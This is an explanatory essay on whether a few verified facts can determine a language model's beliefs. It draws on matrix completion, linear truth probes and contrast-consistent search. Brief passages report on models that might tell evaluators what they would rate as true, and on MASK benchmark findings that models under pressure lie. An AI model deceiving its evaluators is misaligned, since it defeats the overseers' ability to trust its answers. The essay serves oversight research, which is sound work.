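# Do a language model's beliefs have enough structure for a few verified facts to settle the rest?

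## Background: how a few known entries can determine a whole table

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It can answer thousands of questions in the time a person needs to check one answer, and on some subjects it may know more than its users, so checking becomes the bottleneck. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* that even the best experts know only a single narrow area. They cannot confirm an answer outside it, but they can often rule out an option they know from their own field to be wrong.

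An *anchor* is a statement whose truth somebody has verified independently of the model. *Sparse anchoring* means verifying a few statements and inferring the truth of many others from the links between them. Suppose a chemist measures that a compound melts at 80 °C. We can infer that the compound is solid at 20 °C, at 50 °C and at 79 °C, so one measurement lets us check many of the model's answers. But we can't infer whether the compound is poisonous. How far sparse anchoring can go with a language model depends on which of these cases is more common.

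No training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to make a model honest, even if all the feedback is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves this and illustrates it with a model that answers questions about the weather from a station's readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. Developers can see those readings too, so they can reward correct answers about them. Nobody has measured the sunshine, so no reward can depend on it directly. After such training, the model might report its best estimate of the sunshine, or it might give whatever answer its evaluators would rate as true. These two policies can agree on every question the developers can check. The theorem does not establish how often training would produce the second policy, and it leaves open what one might learn by looking inside the model.

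Others have tried to replace human labels with structure. A method called internal coherence maximization searches for a set of true/false labels that is logically consistent and in which the model can predict each label from the rest. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a stand-in for this method that takes less compute, several related methods, and methods that train on easy, checkable questions in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. None was reliable once the data resembled real problems, for instance when some other feature of the text was more salient to the model than truth. The models were two versions of Llama 3.1, well behind the current frontier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol that also needs only a few human judgments, in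 which a user accepts a claim only after it passes a series of checks, each with a bounded chance of letting a false claim through.

### Beliefs, hidden states and probes

A model's *belief* in a statement is the degree of confidence that best predicts how the model answers and acts. Philosophers call this degree a credence. For example, a credence of 0.25 in rain today means treating rain as a one-in-four chance. This definition makes no claim about consciousness. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, recommends broadening the ordinary notions of belief and desire to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds. In this broader sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal.

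A program that only predicts text might still keep track of what is true, because doing so helps it predict what people write. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue this in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, replying to critics who say that such a program cannot know anything. They say the objection confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, for example, and humans came to track the truth, in some domains and some of the time, as a by-product. Whether any language model does the same is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein allow that the answer may be no.

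As a model reads a text, it converts each word into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. The list for a given word at a given layer is called a *hidden state*. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, "New Orleans is in", the last layer's list for the word "in" has to contain everything the model needs to make "Louisiana" a likely continuation and "banana" an unlikely one.

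A *probe* is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train to read some property off the hidden state without seeing the text. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight, add up the products and turn the sum into a probability. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier might learn to solve the task itself, and its success would then be weak evidence of what the hidden state contained. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives this reason for still using linear probes.

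### Filling in a table

The hope behind sparse anchoring has a precise mathematical counterpart in matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers (a matrix) from the known ones. A Netflix prize competition that ended in 2009 made the problem famous. Netflix released about 100 million ratings that some 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films, a little over 1 percent of all possible ratings, and competitors had to predict others. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) begins with an example closer to a language model's beliefs, a table of survey answers with a row for each person, a column for each question, and many entries left blank.

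The blanks could hold anything unless we make some assumption about the table. The usual assumption is that it has low rank. The *rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of underlying factors that reproduces every entry. For film ratings, the factors would be the few traits of taste that make people like one film and dislike another. In a table of rank one, all nonzero rows are multiples of one another. If we know only the first row and first column of the following table, and that it has rank one, we can work out the entries in bold.

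| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 4 | **10** | **8** |
| Row 3 | 6 | **15** | **12** |

Row 2 starts with 4, twice the 2 above it, so its other entries must be twice 5 and twice 4. Row 3 starts with 6, so its other entries are three times those of row 1. The five known entries determine the other four, because each missing entry equals the first number in its row times the top number in its column, divided by the corner entry. For example, the second entry in row 2 is 4 × 5 / 2 = 10.

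With more factors, the arithmetic takes longer but the idea is the same. *Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory* (Singer and Cucuringu, 2009) gives a table of rank two with rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 5, 8) and (3, 8, ?). Because the table has rank two, the third row is a weighted sum of the first two. The only weighted sum that starts with 3 and 8 is twice the second row minus the first, so the missing entry is 2 × 8 − 3 = 13.

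In general, an n-by-n table of rank r contains r(2n − r) free numbers. We can fill in r rows freely, which takes rn numbers. Each of the remaining n − r rows is a mixture of those r rows, and r numbers specify the mixture. The total is rn + r(n − r), or r(2n − r). For the 3-by-3 table of rank one, this is 5, exactly the number of entries known at the start. For a table with 1,000 rows, 1,000 columns and ten factors, it is 19,900, against a million entries. At a fixed rank, the free numbers make up a smaller share of the entries as the table grows, which makes the analogy attractive to anyone who can check only a few answers out of a great many.

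### Where completion fails

If the rank can be as high as n, the formula gives n² free numbers, one for every entry, so the known entries don't constrain the others. Someone who knew eight entries of the 3-by-3 table above, and had no reason to expect a low rank, could put any number in the ninth place.

Low rank alone is not enough either. A table of 100 rows and 100 columns with a single nonzero entry has rank one, but a person who checks 100 of its 10,000 entries at random has only a 1 in 100 chance of finding that entry. Otherwise, they will see only zeros and conclude that the whole table is zero. Candès and Recht note that even checking a random 90 percent of the entries would miss the nonzero one time in ten. The multiply-and-divide recipe does not help, since it would nearly always mean dividing zero by zero.

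The information in this table is concentrated in one entry instead of being spread across many. (Matrix theory calls a table "incoherent" when its information is spread out, which does not mean that its entries contradict each other.) To measure concentration, Candès and Recht project each of the n coordinate axes onto the r-dimensional space that the table's columns span, multiply the largest squared length by n/r, and then do the same for the rows. The result lies between 1, when every row or column has an equal share in the factors, and n/r, when a single one has a factor all to itself. The 100-by-100 table with one exceptional entry scores 100, the worst possible, while a table of the same size and rank with the same nonzero number everywhere scores 1. Recht (2009) writes in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* that when the score is low, each entry can be expected to provide about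 the same amount of information. It therefore matters little which entries a person checks.

The known entries must also be linked to one another. The next table also has rank one, and an observer sees only its two diagonal blocks, which are the four entries at the top left and the four at the bottom right.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 5 | 2/c | 4/c |
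| Row 2 | 6 | 10 | 4/c | 8/c |
| Row 3 | 3c | 5c | 2 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 9c | 15c | 6 | 12 |

Any nonzero value of c gives a rank-one table that agrees with every entry the observer has seen. The top right corner is 4 if c = 1 and 2 if c = 2, and the two visible blocks can't show which is correct. The observer has eight entries, and a 4-by-4 table of rank one has only seven free numbers. But three entries already fix each block, so the fourth is redundant, and none of the eight relates one block to the other. A single entry from either unseen block would determine c, and therefore the whole table.

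For rank one, there is an exact test. Suppose each row and each column is a point, and a line joins a row to a column whenever their shared entry is known. A rank-one table without zeros has a unique completion if and only if the lines connect all the points into one piece. *Identifiability in Two-Layer Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2021) restates this result and notes that one can then complete the table by solving a series of equations with one unknown each. Higher ranks have no such simple test, and a connected pattern can still leave more than one answer. Singer and Cucuringu give a symmetric rank-two table with rows (1, 2, ?), (2, 5, 8) and (?, 8, 13). The missing number, which is the same in both gaps, could be either 3 or 3.4.

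Candès and Recht proved that all of these obstacles can be overcome under certain conditions. If a large table has low rank and is spread out, and we know enough entries chosen uniformly at random, then with very high probability only one table of such low rank matches them, and a practical computation recovers every entry exactly. The number of known entries required is larger than the number of free numbers, but for low ranks it can be a share of the table that shrinks toward zero as the table grows. The computation finds the table that matches the known entries and has the smallest sum of factor strengths (the singular values), because searching directly for the lowest rank would take far too long. The theorem needs no separate assumption about links between the known entries, because a large enough random sample supplies them.

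That last advantage is lost when the sample is not random, and people rarely check facts at random because they are limited to what they can check. *Matrix Completion from General Deterministic Sampling Patterns* (2023) drops the assumption of randomness and derives a guarantee from the pattern of known entries, based on how well connected the drawing of rows and columns is and how evenly the known entries are spread across them.

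### From tables to beliefs

A model's beliefs are not literally this kind of matrix. They have no natural rows and columns, and a statement is true or false, so one cannot multiply it by a scale factor. Logic, meaning and statistical regularity connect statements, whereas multiplication connects the entries of a rank-one table. Each known answer in the survey also belongs to the table one wants to complete, but an anchor is a fact about the world. Some of the links may be regularities in the model's own answers, which can be orderly even when they are wrong.

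The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about beliefs, and sparse anchoring needs a counterpart to each of its conditions. The counterpart of low rank is having few *free choices*, the independent yes/no decisions left in a set of beliefs after one enforces all the links between them. (Rank has other senses for beliefs, and a low rank in one of them doesn't always mean few free choices.) The counterpart of a spread-out table is that errors show up in many answers, because an isolated error is as hard to find as the one exception among 9,999 zeros. Every component, a group of beliefs linked to one another but to nothing outside the group, must also contain at least one anchor, and may need more. If the links within a component leave k free choices open, it can be filled in 2 to the power k ways. Checking one statement isn't guaranteed to rule out more than half of them, so k is the fewest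 checks that can always suffice.

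## Four meanings of rank for a set of beliefs

The "rank" of a model's beliefs can mean at least four things. All four measure how compactly we can describe something, but a small value for one does not guarantee a small value for another.

*Directional rank* is the number of directions in hidden-state space that encode truth value. When this rank is one, a linear probe can separate the statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false by measuring each hidden state's position along that direction.

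*Rewording rank* is how many numbers it takes to describe a model's answers to one question asked in many ways. Suppose we ask a model how likely rain is, whether to take an umbrella and whether to bet on a dry day. If a single credence predicts all three answers, the rewording rank is one.

*Survey rank* is the matrix rank of a table with a row for each question and a column for each respondent, which may be a person or a model. If every answer were the respondent's position on a left–right scale multiplied by a constant for that question, the survey rank would be one.

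The fourth meaning of rank is the number of *free choices* that the links between different questions leave open. Sparse anchoring requires this number to be small. The other three ranks can all equal one even when there are as many free choices as questions.

### Two models that look alike to a probe

Suppose a model holds 1,000 beliefs about unrelated matters, such as the birthplace of a minor composer, the boiling point of a solvent and the year a bridge opened. A single linear probe reads them all perfectly, and the model gives the same answer however a user words the question. The directional rank and the rewording rank of these beliefs are both one. Suppose also that 100 of the beliefs are false, each for its own reason, so that what caused the error about the composer's birthplace had no effect on what the model learned about the solvent.

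These beliefs contain 1,000 free choices. A person could verify 999 of the beliefs and still not know whether the last one is true. Someone who checks 100 at random can expect to find about 10 errors and can then estimate that roughly a tenth of the other 900 are false, but can't tell which ones. An error rate may be enough for deciding whether to use the model, but the goal of sparse anchoring is to determine whether particular statements are true.

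Now suppose another model has worked out 1,000 sums that all require carrying, but it never carries. It believes that 27 + 15 = 32 and that 38 + 46 = 74. A probe could read these beliefs just as well, and the answers could be just as stable under rewording. This model has 1,000 false beliefs rather than 100, but they are far easier to check because they all depend on whether the model carries. A person who knows this can check one sum and infer that the other 999 are wrong.

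In practice the number is a little higher than one, because different faulty rules can produce the same wrong answer. A model that subtracts ten from every total would also answer 32 and 74. We would need a sum such as 157 + 268 to tell the two rules apart, where failing to carry gives 315 and subtracting ten gives 415.

| | 1,000 unrelated facts | 1,000 sums, one faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rank | 1 | 1 |
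| Rewording rank | 1 | 1 |
| Survey rank | depends on the other respondents | depends on the other respondents |
| Free choices | 1,000 | about 1 |

Survey rank has no fixed value for the model with the unrelated beliefs, because it is a property of a group of models. Fifty identical copies of that model would give a table with fifty identical columns, which has rank 1, even though each copy still has 1,000 free choices. Fifty models that each made different mistakes could give a table with rank as high as 50.

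Schoolchildren often make systematic errors, like the model that never carries. Brown and Van Lehn describe how their group used diagnostic programs to analyze thousands of students' work and build an extensive catalogue of these errors in subtraction, which they call "bugs". VanLehn's *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* describes a bug as a small, local misconception. A teacher who identifies a student's bug can predict many of that student's wrong answers.

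The evidence that the same is true of language models is mixed. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models from 2025 and earlier, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long and write only the answer. Many of the mistakes were failures to carry when a column added up to 10, or needless carries when it added up to 9. These mistakes largely fitted a statistical model in which each such borderline column goes wrong independently with some probability p, so a sum with n of them is right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2 percent, a sum with ten borderline columns is right about 82 percent of the time. A person who finds one of these errors learns a little about p but can't tell which other sums are wrong.

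Another common mistake, which had more of a pattern, was to shift one of the numbers sideways by a few digits before adding. Most of GPT-5's errors were of this kind, and it was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, probably because its software splits long numbers into groups of three digits. So even in addition, where a single rule determines every correct answer, some errors follow a rule while others look accidental.

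### One number for each case

The most direct evidence that rewording rank can equal one comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), a study of nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each domain. In the medical domain, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players have hidden roles, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the scientific domain, it forecast which of two conditions in a survey experiment would produce the higher average outcome.

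Smolin and Wilder gave the model 16 prompts about each case. Three asked how likely the event was, one as a number, one on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 asked for yes/no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of those came in matched sets of three. In each set, one prompt told the model to act if the probability reached a stated threshold, one offered a bet, and one stated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm.

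The three versions are equivalent for anyone who maximizes expected points. If a bet gains r points when the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise, its expected gain at probability p is pr − (1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). With r = 4, the bet is worth taking when p is above 20 percent. The same calculation gives 20 percent when the penalty for a missed case is four times the penalty for a false alarm.

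If the model acts on a belief, one degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, should account for all 16 answers about a case. Smolin and Wilder note that this claim would be empty without some restriction, because the digits of a single real number can in principle list any pattern of answers. They therefore required that, for each yes/no prompt j, the log-odds of a "yes" equal αⱼ + βⱼ × the log-odds of z, with βⱼ positive so that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The values of αⱼ and βⱼ are the same for all cases in the domain, while z differs from case to case.

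They fitted these relations on some of the cases and tested them on others. They inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Concordance generalizes AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. On both measures, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The highly capable models scored 0.8 to 0.95, and z explained between 60 and 90 percent of the variance in their answers. Scores tended to rise with general capability, and less capable models scored much lower.

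Smolin and Wilder also tried using two numbers for each case and, separately, replacing the simple relation with a more flexible curve. Across all 27 combinations of model and domain, both variants predicted nearly as well as the original but no better. For the most capable models, the simple relation also stayed accurate when the fitting had excluded a whole way of framing the decision, a whole domain, or both. For the best models, a single request for a probability recovered over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, so finding out what such a model believes about a case may take only one question.

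This stability has limits. Weaker models often demanded a higher probability before accepting a bet than before making an equivalent decision. Beliefs also shifted as a model reasoned. When Smolin and Wilder had two of the models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 12B, reason about the same case several times before giving a probability, about half of the variation in the answers on a given case came from which chain of reasoning preceded them. Political positions may be even less stable. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the positions models express as heavily dependent on prompt wording and role instructions.

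Even a rewording rank of exactly one does not determine the number of free choices. In the kidney domain, the fitted description of one model has a few dozen settings that all patients share, plus 500 values of z, one for each patient. The same pattern appears in matrix completion, where a table with m rows, n columns and rank r has r(m + n − r) free numbers, by the reasoning of the previous section. A rank-one table of 500 patients by 16 prompts has 515 free numbers, far fewer than its 8,000 entries. The whole reduction comes from the 16 columns, because a few answers about one patient determine the other answers about that patient, but every additional patient adds another free number.

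Suppose a laboratory test proves that patient 17 has kidney disease, and the model had given that patient a z of 0.1. The model was badly wrong about patient 17, but we can infer something about patient 18 only if we know that the model's errors about the two patients have a common source. They might, for instance if the model gives too little weight to age. The 500 beliefs could then involve few free choices, but Smolin and Wilder's method infers each z separately and was not meant to look for such links.

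### Constraint between beliefs

Political scientists have studied links between beliefs since *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes bound together by some form of "constraint". Static constraint is how well we can predict a person's other attitudes from one we already know. In Converse's example, a person who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes nationalizing private industries and steeply progressive income taxes. Dynamic constraint is the probability that a change in one belief requires the person to change others. Converse considered logic its most obvious source, since a change in the truth of one proposition can force changes in others.

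A logical link between beliefs can rule out very little. Converse observes that nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a better budget balance at once. We can turn this into three factual claims, that spending rose last year, that revenue fell and that the balance improved. Logic excludes only one of the eight combinations of true and false, the one in which all three claims are true. Seven remain, so the number of free choices drops only from 3 to about 2.8 (the base-2 logarithm of 7). If we verify that spending rose and revenue fell, we know that the balance did not improve. But if we find only that spending did not rise, we still have to check both of the other claims. Even if revenue did not fall either, the balance might not have improved, because spending and revenue might both have stayed the same.

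Converse thought that most constraint in political belief is social in origin. People adopt packages of opinions and know which ones go together, often without knowing why. Such links can mislead anyone who applies them to another group. The Shakers, for example, dressed plainly and kept out of politics, much like the Amish, but they prized labor-saving devices and built a prototype of the washing machine. A visitor who knew the Amish would have wrongly expected the Shakers to distrust machines.

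Researchers usually measure static constraint as the average correlation between attitudes across many people, which ties it closely to survey rank. But a link across people need not exist within any one of them. Brandt and Morgan (2021), in *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems*, followed the same people in the Netherlands and the United States over periods of between six months and ten years. The correlations between people were larger than the correlations within a person over time, and some of them even had the opposite sign. (Typing offers a familiar parallel. Fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones, while any given typist makes more mistakes by speeding up.)

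A table of many respondents can hide real links between attitudes as well as suggest false ones. *Beyond constraint* (Bertero, 2025) uses simulated data to illustrate a case in which two attitudes are tightly linked among each party's voters, but in opposite directions, so the correlation nearly disappears in the population as a whole. The same caution applies when the respondents are language models.

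Dynamic constraint is harder to measure, because researchers have to change one belief and see whether others change. Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, did this in survey experiments with ordinary citizens and political elites. They gave randomly chosen participants information directly about one issue, then measured attitudes on that issue and related ones. The information mostly changed attitudes on the target issue alone, even among people whose opinions were highly consistent across issues. Coppock and Green suggest that elites may hold consistent opinions partly because others scold them for inconsistency.

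Static constraint within a single model is more relevant to sparse anchoring. The person checking the beliefs draws the inferences, so the model does not have to revise anything. Those inferences depend on whether an error in one belief predicts errors in others. Dynamic constraint matters when developers want to correct a model by changing a few of its beliefs and need the correction to spread.

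### Two jobs for an anchor

An anchor can help us find out what a model believes or whether the model is right. These two tasks can require very different numbers of anchors.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between what a model states, what it believes and what is true. A model lies if its statement differs from its belief and it intends others to accept the statement. It is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. Ren and colleagues put models under pressure to mislead, for example by having them write material for someone who would benefit from a falsehood. They then asked about the same fact in neutral terms three times and took a consistent answer to be the model's belief. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A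 model can therefore have accurate beliefs that its statements don't reveal.

When the task is to read a model's beliefs, anchors are labelled examples for fitting a probe. If the model uses one format for all its beliefs, a few examples may be enough to identify it, just as a traveller can learn from a few conversations whether people in a country nod or shake their heads to say yes. The number of examples needed depends on how complicated the format is and need not grow with the number of beliefs.

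Only the job of judging beliefs depends on free choices. Once the traveller can tell yes from no, they can easily understand each new answer, but they still don't know whether the locals are right about the train times.

The same anchor cannot easily test both a probe and the model's beliefs at once. Suppose a probe indicates that a model treats a statement as false, and an anchor establishes that the statement is true. Either the model is mistaken or the probe has misread it, and we can't tell which from the anchor alone. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this ambiguity by requiring a probe to be accurate only on statements where we know the truth and are confident that the model knows it too. This seems right for testing a probe, but it assumes that the model's beliefs about those statements are correct, which is what a test of the beliefs is meant to establish.

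### From one direction to a few anchors

The finding that models represent truth linearly can seem to show that a few verified facts are enough to settle the rest of a model's beliefs. The full argument is as follows.

1. Along one direction in hidden-state space, the statements that a model treats as true separate from those it treats as false.
2. A few labelled statements are enough to find this direction and to tell which end of it means "true".
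3. The direction still tracks the model's beliefs on statements that nobody has checked.
4. Therefore, a few anchors reveal what the model believes about every statement.
5. Therefore, a few anchors settle which statements are true.

The first three premises imply that a few anchors reveal what the model believes, but nothing on the list implies that the anchors settle what is true. The model with 1,000 unrelated beliefs is a counterexample, since it satisfies the first four lines and still has 100 errors that no small set of checks can locate. The missing premise is that the model's errors depend on only a few free choices, and that the person checking knows which beliefs each choice affects.

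All three stated premises are open to dispute. On the number of directions, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found that one direction nearly matched a full probe on well-known facts but fell far behind on mixed material, and *From Directions to Cones* (2025) also reports several dimensions. The premise that the direction keeps tracking belief is perhaps the most doubtful. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on statements settled enough to serve as test data, truth coincides with properties such as being easy to verify online, so a probe trained on such data might be detecting one of those properties.

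The premise that a few labels suffice has better support, but the experiment behind it also shows that errors remain when more labels are added. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 labelled questions to find a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers in small models, and used it to choose among the options in a multiple-choice science test. One model chose correctly 60.6 percent of the time with either 50 or 100 labelled questions. Another went from 67.8 percent with 50 to 65.6 percent with 100. Some of the remaining errors may come from misreading the model and some from facts the model never learned, and the scores do not separate the two. More labels of the same kind could at best reduce the misreadings.

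Even if future work confirmed all three premises, the missing premise would still need its own evidence, and the word "rank" makes this easy to overlook. Suppose a perfect probe reads 1,000 beliefs along one direction. The readings form a table with 1,000 rows and one column, which has rank one whatever numbers it contains (unless they are all zero). The formula for free numbers gives 1 × (1,000 + 1 − 1), or 1,000, so the low rank leaves every number in the table free. Any reduction has to come from links between rows.

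## Truth as one direction in the hidden state, and the single label that orients it

When a model's beliefs have a low directional rank, a few verified statements can be enough to read them. In the best case, one is enough to tell the "true" end of the direction from the "false" end, and so to interpret every other statement.

### From sentence pairs to a direction

Researchers start with pairs of sentences that differ in little except their truth, such as "Zagreb is in Croatia" and "Zagreb is in Japan". They run the model on each sentence and record its hidden state at one layer, at the last word or the full stop. Then they subtract one hidden state from the other, which removes most of what the two sentences share, such as topic and grammar. The result still reflects the difference between Croatia and Japan, but the only difference that recurs from pair to pair is the one between true and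 false, if the model represents it.

Averaging is the simplest way to isolate the recurring part. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) did this for LLaMA-13B, using plain statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. The paper computed the mean hidden state μ⁺ of the true statements and the mean μ⁻ of the false ones, and took the truth direction to be θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. If the statements come in pairs, this equals the average of the differences. To score a new statement, subtract the mean hidden state of its dataset from its own hidden state to get x, then compute θ·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. The statement is classified as true if the score is positive.

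Linear probes are usually trained with logistic regression, which fits the boundary that best separates the two classes. Suppose hidden states also vary with how famous a city is, along a direction that partly overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression would tilt the probe's direction to cancel out the effect of fame, so the probe could classify well and still differ from the direction along which truth varies. Taking the difference between the two classes' means avoids this as long as fame and truth are unrelated in the data. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text. These probes generally did poorly at telling true from false, so the truth direction was not just a measure of plausibility.

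Vicidomini's *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses the leading singular vector of the differences instead of their average. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i, this is the unit vector v that maximizes the sum of (v·dᵢ)². It lies along the line on which the differences are longest overall, regardless of which way each one points.

### One label for all the pairs

The two methods respond differently to mislabelled pairs. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers instead of thousands, and somebody mistakenly labelled the false sentence in pair 2 as the true one.

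| | Correct labels | Pair 2 swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Difference for pair 1 | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Difference for pair 2 | (3, −1) | (−3, 1) |
| Difference for pair 3 | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Average difference | (4, 0) | (2, 0.67) |
| Leading singular vector | (1, 0.02) | (1, 0.02) |

The swap halves the first entry of the average and tilts its direction, but the singular vector stays exactly the same. Vicidomini proves that this always happens. Swapping the labels in a pair replaces dᵢ with −dᵢ, which changes the sign of v·dᵢ but not its square. Every candidate direction therefore keeps the same total, and the one that had the largest total before still has it. This holds for any number of swaps, so nobody needs to know which sentence in any pair is true. (The proof assumes that no two directions tie for the largest total. It also fails if one first subtracts the average difference, because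 a swap changes that average.)

The same argument shows that the method cannot determine which end of the line along v corresponds to true, because −v gives the same total as v. One more yes/no fact settles this. If we verify that Zagreb is in Croatia and see which end of the line that sentence falls on, we can tell which sentence in each of the other pairs the model treats as true.

This is sparse anchoring with a single label, but whoever built the pairs had already used some knowledge of the facts. Two statements have four possible combinations of true and false, and knowing that exactly one statement is true leaves two. With 250 such pairs there are 500 yes/no decisions, and the pairing alone settles half of them. The direction reduces the remaining 250 to one, and the anchor settles that. Someone who doesn't know where Zagreb is might pair "Zagreb is in Japan" with "Zagreb is in Peru",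 and because both are false, the difference between their hidden states would add only noise.

A single anchor can also mislead. Suppose the direction puts the two sentences in the right order in 90 percent of pairs. A randomly chosen anchor then has a 10 percent chance of coming from a pair that the direction gets wrong, and we would orient the direction backwards and misread 90 percent of the pairs. Using the majority verdict of five anchors would reduce this risk to just under 1 percent, if the errors are independent.

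### Contrast-consistent search

Exactly one of "Zagreb is in Croatia" and "Zagreb is not in Croatia" is true, so negation gives pairs of statements with opposite truth values without anyone having to know which is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to develop a method called contrast-consistent search. They attached "yes" and then "no" to each of a set of yes/no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and recorded the hidden state for each version. They then subtracted the average "yes" state from each "yes" state, and the average "no" state from each "no" state, so that a probe could not simply detect which word came last.

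The probe computes σ(θ·x + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It thus gives a probability p⁺ that "yes" is the true answer and a probability p⁻ that "no" is. A computer then searches for the θ and b that minimize the average of this loss over all questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The left term penalizes pairs of probabilities that don't sum to one. A probe could avoid that penalty by assigning every statement a probability of one half, so the right term penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. The following cases show why both terms are necessary.

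| p⁺ | p⁻ | Sum-to-one penalty | Confidence penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The loss doesn't use correct answers, so it again leaves one bit undetermined, which is the end of the direction that means "true." Reversing the signs of θ and b turns each probability p into 1 − p. If a probe gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, the reversed probe gives 0.1 and 0.9, and both have a loss of 0.01.

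Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, ranging from film-review sentiment to common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, its accuracy was 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers (adjusted so that each answer came up equally often) and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on labelled examples. To decide which end of the direction meant true, they scored both orientations on the test set and kept the better one. This inflates the method's accuracy only slightly, since with 400 test questions it would raise the average score of random guessing from 50 to about 52 percent.

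The method still used a little knowledge of the facts, because Burns and colleagues balanced the datasets so that each answer was right about half the time. If "yes" were always right, subtracting the average "yes" state would remove the truth signal along with the signal for the word itself. A more basic worry is that the loss has no term for truth, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most salient feature left after the subtraction need not be knowledge.

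A simpler variant, which took the leading direction of the differences between "yes" and "no" states, reached 70.1 percent. The search could also work with very few questions, in some cases only one. Truth, or something correlated with it, was therefore among the most prominent differences between the paired states.

The probe did more than repeat the models' answers. When Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. It is unclear why the model's answers got worse, since a series of correct answers had a similar effect, but its hidden states still contained information that its answers no longer reflected.

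Logic might even show which end of the direction means "true", in which case reading a model's beliefs would take no anchors. Suppose two statements fall at opposite ends, so that one is true and the other false. Joining them with "and" makes a false statement, so the end where the joined statement falls must be the "false" end. This works because swapping "true" and "false" everywhere turns "and" into "or". Negation can't settle the question, because the same swap leaves negation unchanged. Burns and colleagues describe the method only as possible in principle, and it requires a model that tracks the truth of compound sentences.

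### Counting the directions

A single direction may not be enough to represent truth, even for simple sentences. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction for statements such as "Zagreb is in Croatia" was roughly at right angles to the direction for the same statements with "not" added. The directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were nearly opposite.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explained such results with a two-dimensional space found in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. A general direction separates true from false across a wide variety of statements. A polarity direction also separates them, but its "true" end flips between affirmative and negated statements.

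If true statements lie a distance g from false ones along the general direction and a distance p along the perpendicular polarity direction, then the step from false to true is (g, p) for affirmative sentences and (g, −p) for negated ones. Multiplying matching entries and adding gives g² − p². If g equals p, the result is zero and the two steps are at right angles, as Marks and Tegmark observed. A probe fitted only to affirmative sentences would then fail to separate true negated sentences from false ones. If p is larger than g, the result is negative, and the probe would score true negated sentences lower than false ones.

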